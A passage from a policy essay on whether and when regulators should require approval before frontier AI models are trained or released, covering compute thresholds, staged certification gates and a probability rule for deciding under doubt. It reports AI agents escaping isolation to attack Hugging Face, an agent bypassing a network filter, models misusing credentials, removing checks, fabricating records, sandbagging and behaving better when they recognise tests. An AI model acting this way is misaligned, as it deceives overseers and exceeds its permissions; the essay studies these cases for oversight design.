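| Independent audits | Only if someone acts on the findings | Whoever receives the auditor's report | If the audit covers their risks | Reputation, plus any penalty in law |
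| Self-restraint | Yes, when the company chooses | Whoever the company tells | When their interests match the company's | Nothing enforceable |

Liability can cover harms that nobody thought to test for, which is a clear advantage over approval. It also does not keep safe models off the market. American developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, California's SB 1047 would have spelled out that duty for catastrophic harms, such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the state's attorney general sue. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

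The AI Now Institute regards establishing liability and causation as significant barriers for claimants, especially when several companies contributed to a product. Even a successful claimant cannot collect more than the developer and its insurers can pay. Liability therefore works better for moderate harms that courts can trace to their source than for a rare catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

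Ball and Ramakrishnan would choose which companies to regulate by their size and activity. In their illustrative wording, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They liken frontier AI to finance, where a lapse inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than to pharmaceuticals, where a maker's actions seldom make a pill more dangerous after it ships. Their approach can cover practices that a model test would miss, such as how a company guards secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff. It also avoids having to decide when an update amounts to a new model, because a company could report regularly on everything it is building.

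Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the largest spenders is compatible with giving officials a veto over particular decisions, because it leaves open what a covered company must do. The options they consider range from disclosure to licences as intrusive as those for nuclear plants. With disclosure alone, officials might read about a dangerous model and have no power to stop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem most persuasive on whom to regulate, though they admit that covering only the largest spenders would stop being enough if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers.

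Independent audits can check a company's claims without making every launch wait for an official's approval. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and California's SB 813 is part of a parallel effort to establish who is qualified to check AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation matters because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. But validated auditors still need a standard to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, whose third-party audits depend on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. If a failed audit automatically blocked release, the auditor would have something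 close to a regulator's veto.

Companies sometimes restrain themselves, as Anthropic did with its phased release of Mythos. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. No law required OpenAI to make this costly decision.

In February, however, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge had applied regardless of what rivals did, and this became its weakness, because a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer.

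The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a public danger, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back, and it had seen two months earlier what its agents could do to another company. Its decision is weak evidence of how a company would handle the harder case of a model that works perfectly for its customers but endangers other people. Anthropic's change of policy suggests that competition would matter a good deal in that case. Competition also helps explain Anthropic's call in June for a statutory power to block unsafe releases, because a rule that binds every company reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution. The same rule might suit an established company for less admirable reasons, but its effect would depend more on its text than on the company's motive.

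The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt to organise this restraint without a statute. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Crowell & Moring list its four layers: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Trump described it as self-policing. The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

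On 3 December officials and the companies added dates, according to CNA. By the end of the month, each company was to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process to keep its models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim to have their board committees meet by the same day.

Because these commitments cover training, they address a danger that an approval requirement at launch would miss. But there is no stated penalty for missing a date, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of quite different difficulty. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination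 to "pace" AI development. A statute could require the same caution of every developer without their having to agree on it.

### Prior permission in China

China has required a form of permission before release since 2023, though with different aims. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other bodies, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without completing the assessment or filing.

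The filing procedure comes from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and resembles registration on paper. A provider files within ten working days of starting its service, and the authorities have 30 working days to record a complete filing or explain a refusal. In practice, however, the Cyberspace Administration has treated filing as a step to finish before launch for public chatbots. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public in August 2023 after obtaining clearance.

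The system shows that officials can run an approval process for a large number of AI services while the industry continues to grow. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge catastrophic risk. Article 4 of the Measures forbids content that incites subversion of state power or harms national unity, as well as discrimination and false information. An official can check a chatbot's answers on forbidden subjects far more easily than its ability to help someone design a weapon. The rules also let the state control speech, which is what American critics of approval fear.

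### When approval is worth its cost

Requiring approval is better than the alternatives when the possible harm is too large or lasting for a recall or damages to repair. When the harm could be repaired, liability gives developers a reason to be careful without delaying safe models. Regulators also need a test whose result would change their decision. If nobody knows what to measure, a government may learn more from disclosure and audits than from applications it cannot assess.

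The approval requirement has to apply before the danger arises, and a refusal has to keep the capability from likely misusers for long enough to be useful. Officials must be able to find the developers who are supposed to apply. The law must also require the regulator to give reasons for its decisions and allow challenges to its delays. Otherwise, the regulator's power to retaliate may do more harm than the requirement prevents.

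The case for a veto is strong, even if the regulator is slow, when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that substantially helps people make a biological weapon in tests, and nothing comparable is available to download. For a minor update to a hosted writing assistant, a veto seems to add little to liability and the developer's ability to withdraw the update. The case for a veto based on hacking ability is between these two. Testers can measure the ability and defenders can use a delay to repair their systems, but competitors may soon offer the same capability.

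The hardest case is a model that might deceive its developers or escape their control. The harm could be permanent, and tests are least reliable for such models. A government might therefore approve all of them if it refuses only on proof of danger, or none if it demands proof of safety.

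## Choosing which models and which stages need approval

The case for a veto depends on the model, so a law has to state which models need approval. It also has to state when, and the two decisions constrain each other. Before training, officials can know how much computation a developer plans to use, but not what the model will be able to do. By the time they can measure its abilities, it may be too late to prevent a theft or an accident during testing.

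### Choosing the models

Current rules mostly select models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same figure and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The frontier AI law California later enacted, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26. None of these requires approval before release. The laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI.

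Drafters of international agreements disagree much more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects eight proposals, four of which give figures. The proposed thresholds for an outright ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and those for requiring a licence or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25. Nobody seems to have found a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research singled out 10^26 as a dangerous level. Supporters of SB 1047 chose it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

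Compute is a useful criterion because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At those rates, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10^24 in 2028, after six halvings, and each operation would cost a quarter as much. If the original run cost $150 million, its equivalent would cost about $600,000. The regulator would want to lower the threshold to catch that equivalent, but also to raise it, because many more firms could afford 10^26 operations.

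The threshold can miss capable models even when it is new. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, drew much of its ability from a later stage of training that rewarded good reasoning, and from using more computation on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. Tools can also add ability without further training. A model that could only describe a task may be able to carry it out once it can browse the web and run code.

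One possible repair is to count inference, the computation that a finished model uses to produce answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes approximating capability by a weighted sum of logarithms:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the formula's weights a and b are equal, a hundredfold increase in inference makes up for a hundredfold cut in training. Customers can choose how much inference to buy after release, so the score depends on how they use the model. A developer applying for permission to train therefore could not give officials a single figure.

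The training total is getting harder to count. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the later stages of training had grown from about 1% of the total to perhaps 10 or 20% by mid-2025. They ask whether a developer should count the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that it restarts. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, everything it does might count as training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference become more alike, inspectors may no longer be able to tell them apart by their patterns of computation.

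Measured capability is closer to the danger the law is meant to prevent. But a developer has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, which, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, gives it a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. The results also depend on how much time and which tools testers give the model. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) recommend using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a second. This weakens the incentive not to look, because every model above the compute threshold must be tested, though a developer could still run the tests half-heartedly.

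Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover combinations that testing each model separately might miss, such as dozens of small models working together, or a capable agent paired with a weaker model that holds dangerous biological data. But any rule aimed at companies has to define which companies it covers. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, but her framework does not define "AI company", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out.

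Some proposals combine the two approaches. Anthropic's framework for a federal law would cover a developer only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, also varies its duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

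A regulator could also ask how closely a new model resembles one it has already approved. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers amend an existing type certificate, so that officials can concentrate on what has changed. This narrows the review, but it can be dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 under an amendment to a 1967 certificate, and its new flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Similarity is even harder to judge in AI, because a slight change to the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did this to Meta's model with one processor and a budget below $200.

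Compute or spending thresholds seem best suited to deciding which developers must test their models, and capability thresholds to deciding which must wait for permission. Someone has to keep revising both. According to Weil and colleagues, the final version of SB 1047 adjusted only for inflation. They would have a named body review the definition of covered models at regular intervals. To stop that body from extending its powers to ordinary chatbots, they suggest writing a purpose into the statute, such as covering only models that are the most advanced in some field or that materially increase a named risk.

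### What a release gate misses

An incident in July 2026 shows that a model can do harm before it reaches a customer. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

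On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

Like the Hugging Face break-in, this incident happened before public release, so requiring approval for release would not have prevented it. Requiring approval before internal use might not have covered either incident, if the law counted only productive work as use and excluded training and testing. Officials cannot forbid a developer to run a model until testing is complete, because testing requires running it, but they can require approval of the place where the developer runs the tests.

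### What officials can check before training

The obvious objection to requiring approval before training is that there is no model to test yet. An official who refused a training run because of what the model might become would largely be guessing. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training and may be indeterminate until it ends. Developers can forecast average performance from the amount of computation, but Salvador concedes that such forecasts may miss abilities that appear suddenly.

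The data centre, the network and the staff's access rights, by contrast, exist before the model does. Inspectors can try to send data out of the test environment, copy a dummy file of weights, or trigger an alarm to see whether it reaches someone with the authority to stop the run. Before the July test, they could have asked whether the agents had any channel to one another or to the internet, and how quickly OpenAI would notice if the agents found one. Salvador would grade data centres by the strength of the attacker they could resist. The regulator could certify a site in advance for models up to a given security level, so the developer would not need a full inspection before every run.

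Whether containment is adequate depends partly on the model, since an environment that holds one model may not hold a more capable successor. Salvador therefore requires a "safety buffer", meaning precautions strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer forecasts, so that a slightly low forecast does less harm. This makes requiring approval before training worthwhile, provided that officials use it mainly to judge security and do not demand proof that an unbuilt model will be safe.

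The later gates deal with different dangers. Before internal use, officials need to know what the developer will connect the model to. If a firm uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets (an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan), the risk depends partly on its staff and other systems. A limited release may need only a short review because it is comparatively easy to reverse, and what the first users find can inform the next decision. General release exposes the safeguards to far more people who may try to defeat them. If the developer plans to publish the weights, this is also the last gate at which a refusal can work.

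### The "Certified Safe" proposal, gate by gate

*Certified Safe* turns these ideas into four successive approval gates. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration, which Salvador places in the Department of Energy, would run them.

| Gate | What the developer submits | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| End of planning | A compute report | Whether the model needs certification, normally because pretraining and fine-tuning together will exceed 10^26 operations |
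| Before training | A Training Authorization Application | Whether the forecasts are credible, and the safety measures and sites adequate |
| End of training | The finished model and a certification plan | Whether the planned experiments would show that the model meets the agreed requirements |
| Before deployment | Results and supporting arguments | Whether the model meets the requirements, and where the developer may deploy it |

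The first gate is meant to exempt most projects from the agency's review. It is deliberately flexible, so officials could still include a model that is slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design. Without this discretion, a model like o1-mini would be screened out at the first gate, before the tests that might reveal its abilities.

At the second gate, a board of officials and independent experts reviews the application, including the range of performance the developer expects at each training checkpoint. The board could pause the run if the model already matched the best existing model a third of the way through training and looked likely to improve much further.

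During the months of training, the agency and the developer write down the requirements in a "certification basis" and the matching experiments in a "certification plan". Doing this in parallel saves time and lets officials add requirements as new abilities appear. For example, if the model proved able to navigate the internet, they could require it to respect websites' instructions to automated visitors.

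After training, the developer runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, ideally without revealing in advance which ones. If the model passes, the agency issues a "model deployment card", which lists the permitted settings and makes any other deployment illegal. The agency also issues instructions for later tests, incident reports and inspections.

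Under Salvador's scheme, a model needs a card even for internal use, though one reserved for trusted staff could face fewer requirements than a public one. This rule is strict because a developer's engineers could not use a finished model in their work until certification ended, while competitors elsewhere might already be using theirs. The scheme would be less burdensome if it granted a separate, earlier approval for internal use under the security measures already in force.

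### Aircraft and reactors

Salvador took the sequence from FAA type certification but moved the first prohibition earlier. An aircraft manufacturer may build a prototype before the FAA approves the design, and needs only an experimental certificate to fly it. The FAA and the manufacturer settle early which standards the aircraft must meet. These can be very exact, such as the rule that a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% on part of the take-off path. The FAA also writes special conditions for novel features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. For a large airliner, the standards in force on the date of application normally apply for five years. Before it spends most of the money, the manufacturer therefore knows what it will have to prove, though not whether it will succeed.

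The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made decisions both late and early in a plant's development. Under its older, two-step process, a company gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, and later applies for a licence to operate the plant. The company can therefore spend the money to build a plant before it knows whether the plant will be allowed to operate. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its construction permit in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, new rules required an emergency plan for the surrounding area. The county refused to take part in one, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

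That same year, the Commission created a combined licence, which settles the design, the site and the operating conditions before construction begins. The licence lists inspections and tests, with criteria for passing them. Once the Commission finds that the plant meets the criteria, the owner can load fuel without a second full licensing review. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received the first such licences in 2012, and both now operate. The US Energy Information Administration reports that they cost more than $30 billion instead of the expected $14 billion, and opened about seven years late.

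Much of the overrun came from construction problems and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, so it is poor evidence that early licensing raises costs. The overrun does show that settling the legal questions early cannot make a new kind of project predictable. Early approval also made changes harder. When inspectors found in 2012 that reinforcing steel in a foundation differed from the approved design, the owners had to get the licence amended before pouring the concrete. Companies with unfamiliar designs, including Kairos Power and TerraPower, have since chosen the two-step process, which lets them start with a preliminary design.

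A new frontier model is more like those unfamiliar reactors than a repeat of an old one. To grant Tern a combined licence before training, officials would have to list every result that would entitle Marlow to release it, without knowing which abilities they would need to test. Separate approvals for training and release would suit Tern better, with the first covering only security and containment. Marlow would still risk paying for a model it could not sell. But within months of starting, it would learn whether it could release Tern, and it might get permission for a restricted use even if the regulator refused a general release.

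### When a model changes

As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act give a firm that modifies someone else's model the legal duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold exempts thousands of small modifiers, but it would also exempt anyone who removed a model's safeguards for $200. *Certified Safe* bases review on the change itself. If Marlow fine-tuned Tern to fix a safety problem after approval, it would notify the agency and keep the model in service while officials repeated as many tests as the change warranted. Weil and colleagues would merge duplicate paperwork for similar models, but extend rules against particular dangers to derivatives, including smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs.

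Suppose Marlow trains Tern with 2 × 10^26 operations. It then fine-tunes a version for legal work, using another 4 × 10^24 operations, or 2% as many. It makes a third version by connecting the original model to a web browser and letting it run code, with no further training. In tests, Tern completes 20% of a set of simulated network break-ins, the legal version 21%, and the version with tools 55%.

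Two invented rules show how these choices can differ. The compute rule requires approval before training and before general release for any run above 10^26 operations. A later version counts as new only if it adds more than a third of the original compute. The capability rule covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It requires approval of the site before training, then separate approvals before internal use, limited release and general release. A later version needs the last three approvals again if its break-in score is more than ten percentage points above that of the last approved version.

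| | Gates under the compute rule | Gates under the capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tern, the base model | Training; general release | Training site; internal use; limited release; general release |
| Fine-tuned legal version | None | None, once a screening test shows little change |
| Version with new tools | None | Internal use; limited release; general release |

The compute rule does not cover the version that matters most. Counting each version's inherited compute would not help much, because the legal version and every minor correction to Tern would then exceed 10^26 too. The capability rule requires the right version to go back to the regulator, but Marlow has to test every update, and a test of break-ins would not detect a new ability in biology.

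Both rules also assume that Marlow adds the tools. If a small customer connects the approved base model to the same software, neither rule requires anyone to apply for approval. The regulator can narrow this gap by testing Tern with the best available tools before approving it, as Salvador recommends, but it cannot test Tern with tools that nobody has built yet.

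## Choosing the evidence and the standard of proof

Officials deciding whether to approve a model's training or release rarely have conclusive evidence. The law can settle in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive (the burden of proof) and how strong the evidence has to be (the standard of proof).

### Who has to prove what

If Marlow carries the burden of proof, it cannot release Tern until it shows that Tern is safe enough. If the regulator carries the burden, Marlow may release Tern unless officials show that it is dangerous. American drug law moved the burden onto companies in stages. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1962 amendments, passed after the thalidomide disaster, extended the FDA's time to object from 60 days to 180 and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

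The developer is the obvious party to carry the burden of proof, because it has the model, the engineers and the money for tests. But safety is harder to prove than danger, because one successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, even if a thousand earlier attacks did not succeed. In Salvador's scheme, the agency's list of requirements makes the task manageable, but any danger that officials forget to list goes untested. He says the main obstacles to his scheme include writing a comprehensive list and devising reliable experiments to match it.

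OpenAI has accepted the burden of proof in principle. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed on 30 November that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. The standard of proof is vaguer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. A regulator that copied those words would still have to decide how small the risk must be.

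### What each kind of evidence can establish

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a simulated network. A success is strong evidence of an ability, because a model cannot fake one it lacks. A failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools, or the model may have underperformed deliberately (sandbagging). Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Developers sometimes act before the results are conclusive. In August OpenAI applied its strictest controls to its unreleased Astra model on preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest level of hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI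 puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Safeguard tests measure how often the protections around a model stop misuse. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June blocked the reported attack on Fable 5 in over 99% of cases, which is good evidence about that attack and much weaker evidence about others. Even a 99% block rate may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

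A security review examines the environment in which the developer keeps and runs the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If the models fail, OpenAI has evidence that its defences hold against them, though not necessarily against their successors.

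Officials also need to know how a model behaves when it has the ability and the opportunity to cause harm. OpenAI gives automated auditors large amounts of computation to search for such behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the auditors found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user. Ordinary use can reveal more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared when staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. A regulator can get similar evidence from a limited release, though this exposes some people to the model before the evidence is complete.

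A safety case connects these results to a conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits that conclusion to a given context, so an argument for letting Marlow's engineers use Tern would not support publishing its weights. Marlow might argue that its engineers can use Tern safely because Tern cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice if it tried, and someone could stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and officials can look for the claim with the weakest support.

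The developer writes the safety case, so it may leave out anything that hurts its application. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses this problem within the company. It calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

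The Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how the safety case for a training run is reviewed. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that identifies flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later discover a problem that undermines the safety case, they must be ready to pause every affected run.

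The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to outside customers. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. A regulator deciding on approval could ask for the same documents, but it would want someone who doesn't work for OpenAI to write the dissenting report.

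### A rule for deciding under doubt

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a simple calculation gives a starting point.

Let p be the probability that Tern would cause serious harm if approved, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit of approval, measured in the same units. Refusal is worth nothing. Approval brings B and costs H with probability p, so on average it is worth B − pH. This is above zero when

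p < B/H

If the harm H would also destroy the benefit B, the limit becomes B/(B + H), which is close to B/H when H is much larger than B.

Suppose B is 1 and H is 100, so the regulator should approve Tern if the chance of harm is below 1%. Officials first estimate that chance at 2%, so they would refuse Tern without a test. They then run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

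Of 10,000 models like Tern, 200 would be dangerous. The test would pass 40 of the dangerous models and 8,820 of the 9,800 safe ones. If Tern passes, the chance that it is dangerous is therefore 40 in 8,860, or 0.45%, and the regulator should approve it.

Now suppose that some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so the test catches only 40% of all dangerous models. The same pass from Tern is then weaker evidence of safety. It leaves a 1.34% chance that the model is dangerous, and the regulator should refuse.

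If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, it will also catch 40% of the dangerous models that remain, and a model that passes both tests will have a 0.90% chance of being dangerous, just low enough to approve. But the errors are unlikely to be independent if a model that recognises one test can also recognise the next. Suppose that half of the dangerous models recognise every test and evade detection, and that each test catches 80% of the other half. Each test alone still catches 40% of the dangerous models. But after two tests, all 100 models that recognise tests remain, along with 4 of the others, and the chance that a model that passed both is dangerous is 1.29%.

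| Result for Tern | Dangerous models remaining | Safe models remaining | Chance that Tern is dangerous | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 200 | 9,800 | 2.00% | Refuse |
| Pass, with 80% detection | 40 | 8,820 | 0.45% | Approve |
| Pass, with 40% detection | 120 | 8,820 | 1.34% | Refuse |
| Two passes, 40% detection, independent errors | 72 | 7,938 | 0.90% | Approve |
| Two passes, 40% detection, half recognise every test | 104 | 7,938 | 1.29% | Refuse |

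A third test of the same kind would catch almost no additional dangerous models but would wrongly flag another tenth of the safe ones, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous would rise to 1.39%. A regulator gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as a security review that does not depend on how the model behaves.

On the same figures, the burden of proof could decide whether Tern is approved. Even if Tern fails the test that detects 80% of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous is only 14%, because safe models are much more common. An official who had to prove that Tern was more likely than not to be dangerous could not refuse it. If Marlow had to prove a 99.9% chance of safety, it could not get approval even if Tern passed. Under the B/H rule, the strength of evidence required depends on the stakes.

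### When models recognise tests

The fall in detection from 80% to 40% is hypothetical, but models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which from ordinary use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models in the study.

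Li and colleagues asked directly, so they measured an ability that a model might not use unprompted. Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they do use it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers linked an internal recognition of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, which a regulator would need to know.

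A model that recognises it is being tested can look safer than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. When the instructions included a line saying that the model was in a benchmark, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an older experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and saw more covert misbehaviour.

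The evidence from robot control is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But suspicion did not seem to affect outcomes systematically across the study. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, guessed that the test probably required it to pour a liquid anyway, and poured it.

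Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time, whereas those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. Telling models that they were in a test did not change their behaviour significantly, but telling them what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed it a good deal. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

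A regulator therefore cannot correct for models recognising tests by marking every result down by a fixed amount. It needs evidence about the test as well as the model. The method in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer in place of the old one. This makes the test more like ordinary use, but Infobae reports that a model may still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses. In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express.

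The term "evaluation awareness" may cover several things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. None of this work gives the share of dangerous models that a given test would catch, which is needed to apply the B/H rule.

### When models outgrow tests

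A test also loses value when almost every model does well on it, because it can no longer show how much more capable the next model is. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. No model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing, but by 2024 the best scored 90%, about the same as human experts. METR tests the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. It reached a similar limit in May 2026, when it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

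A developer seeking approval can argue that a model is too weak to do harm as long as the model fails tests of dangerous ability. Once the model succeeds at those tests, the developer has to show that safeguards would prevent the harm, which is harder to prove.

Passing a safety test is also weak evidence of safety if dangerous models pass almost as often as safe ones. If 99% of safe models and 98% of dangerous ones pass, a pass lowers the chance that Tern is dangerous only from 2% to 1.98%. Marlow could truthfully advertise an excellent score even though the regulator had learned almost nothing from the test.

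### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation began with a 2% chance of danger, but officials may have no good basis for any such figure, a problem Carpenter and Ezell call Knightian uncertainty. Officials can still check how much their decision depends on the figure. With a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, a pass justifies approval for any starting figure up to about 4.3%. The regulator can therefore approve a model that passes if reasonable estimates run from 1% to 3%, without settling on one of them. If the estimates run as high as 10%, the decision depends on which one the regulator picks, and the formula makes that decision look more precise than it is.

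The size of the harm may be just as uncertain. If officials set H to the worst outcome anyone can imagine, the limit falls almost to zero and they will refuse everything. Carpenter and Ezell warn against such a rule and argue that anyone who imagines the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

H also depends on whether anyone can stop the harm after it starts. Suppose Marlow keeps Tern on its own servers and could withdraw it after a tenth of the damage had occurred. H falls from 100 to 10, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%. The same evidence could therefore justify letting customers use Tern through an API but not publishing its weights.

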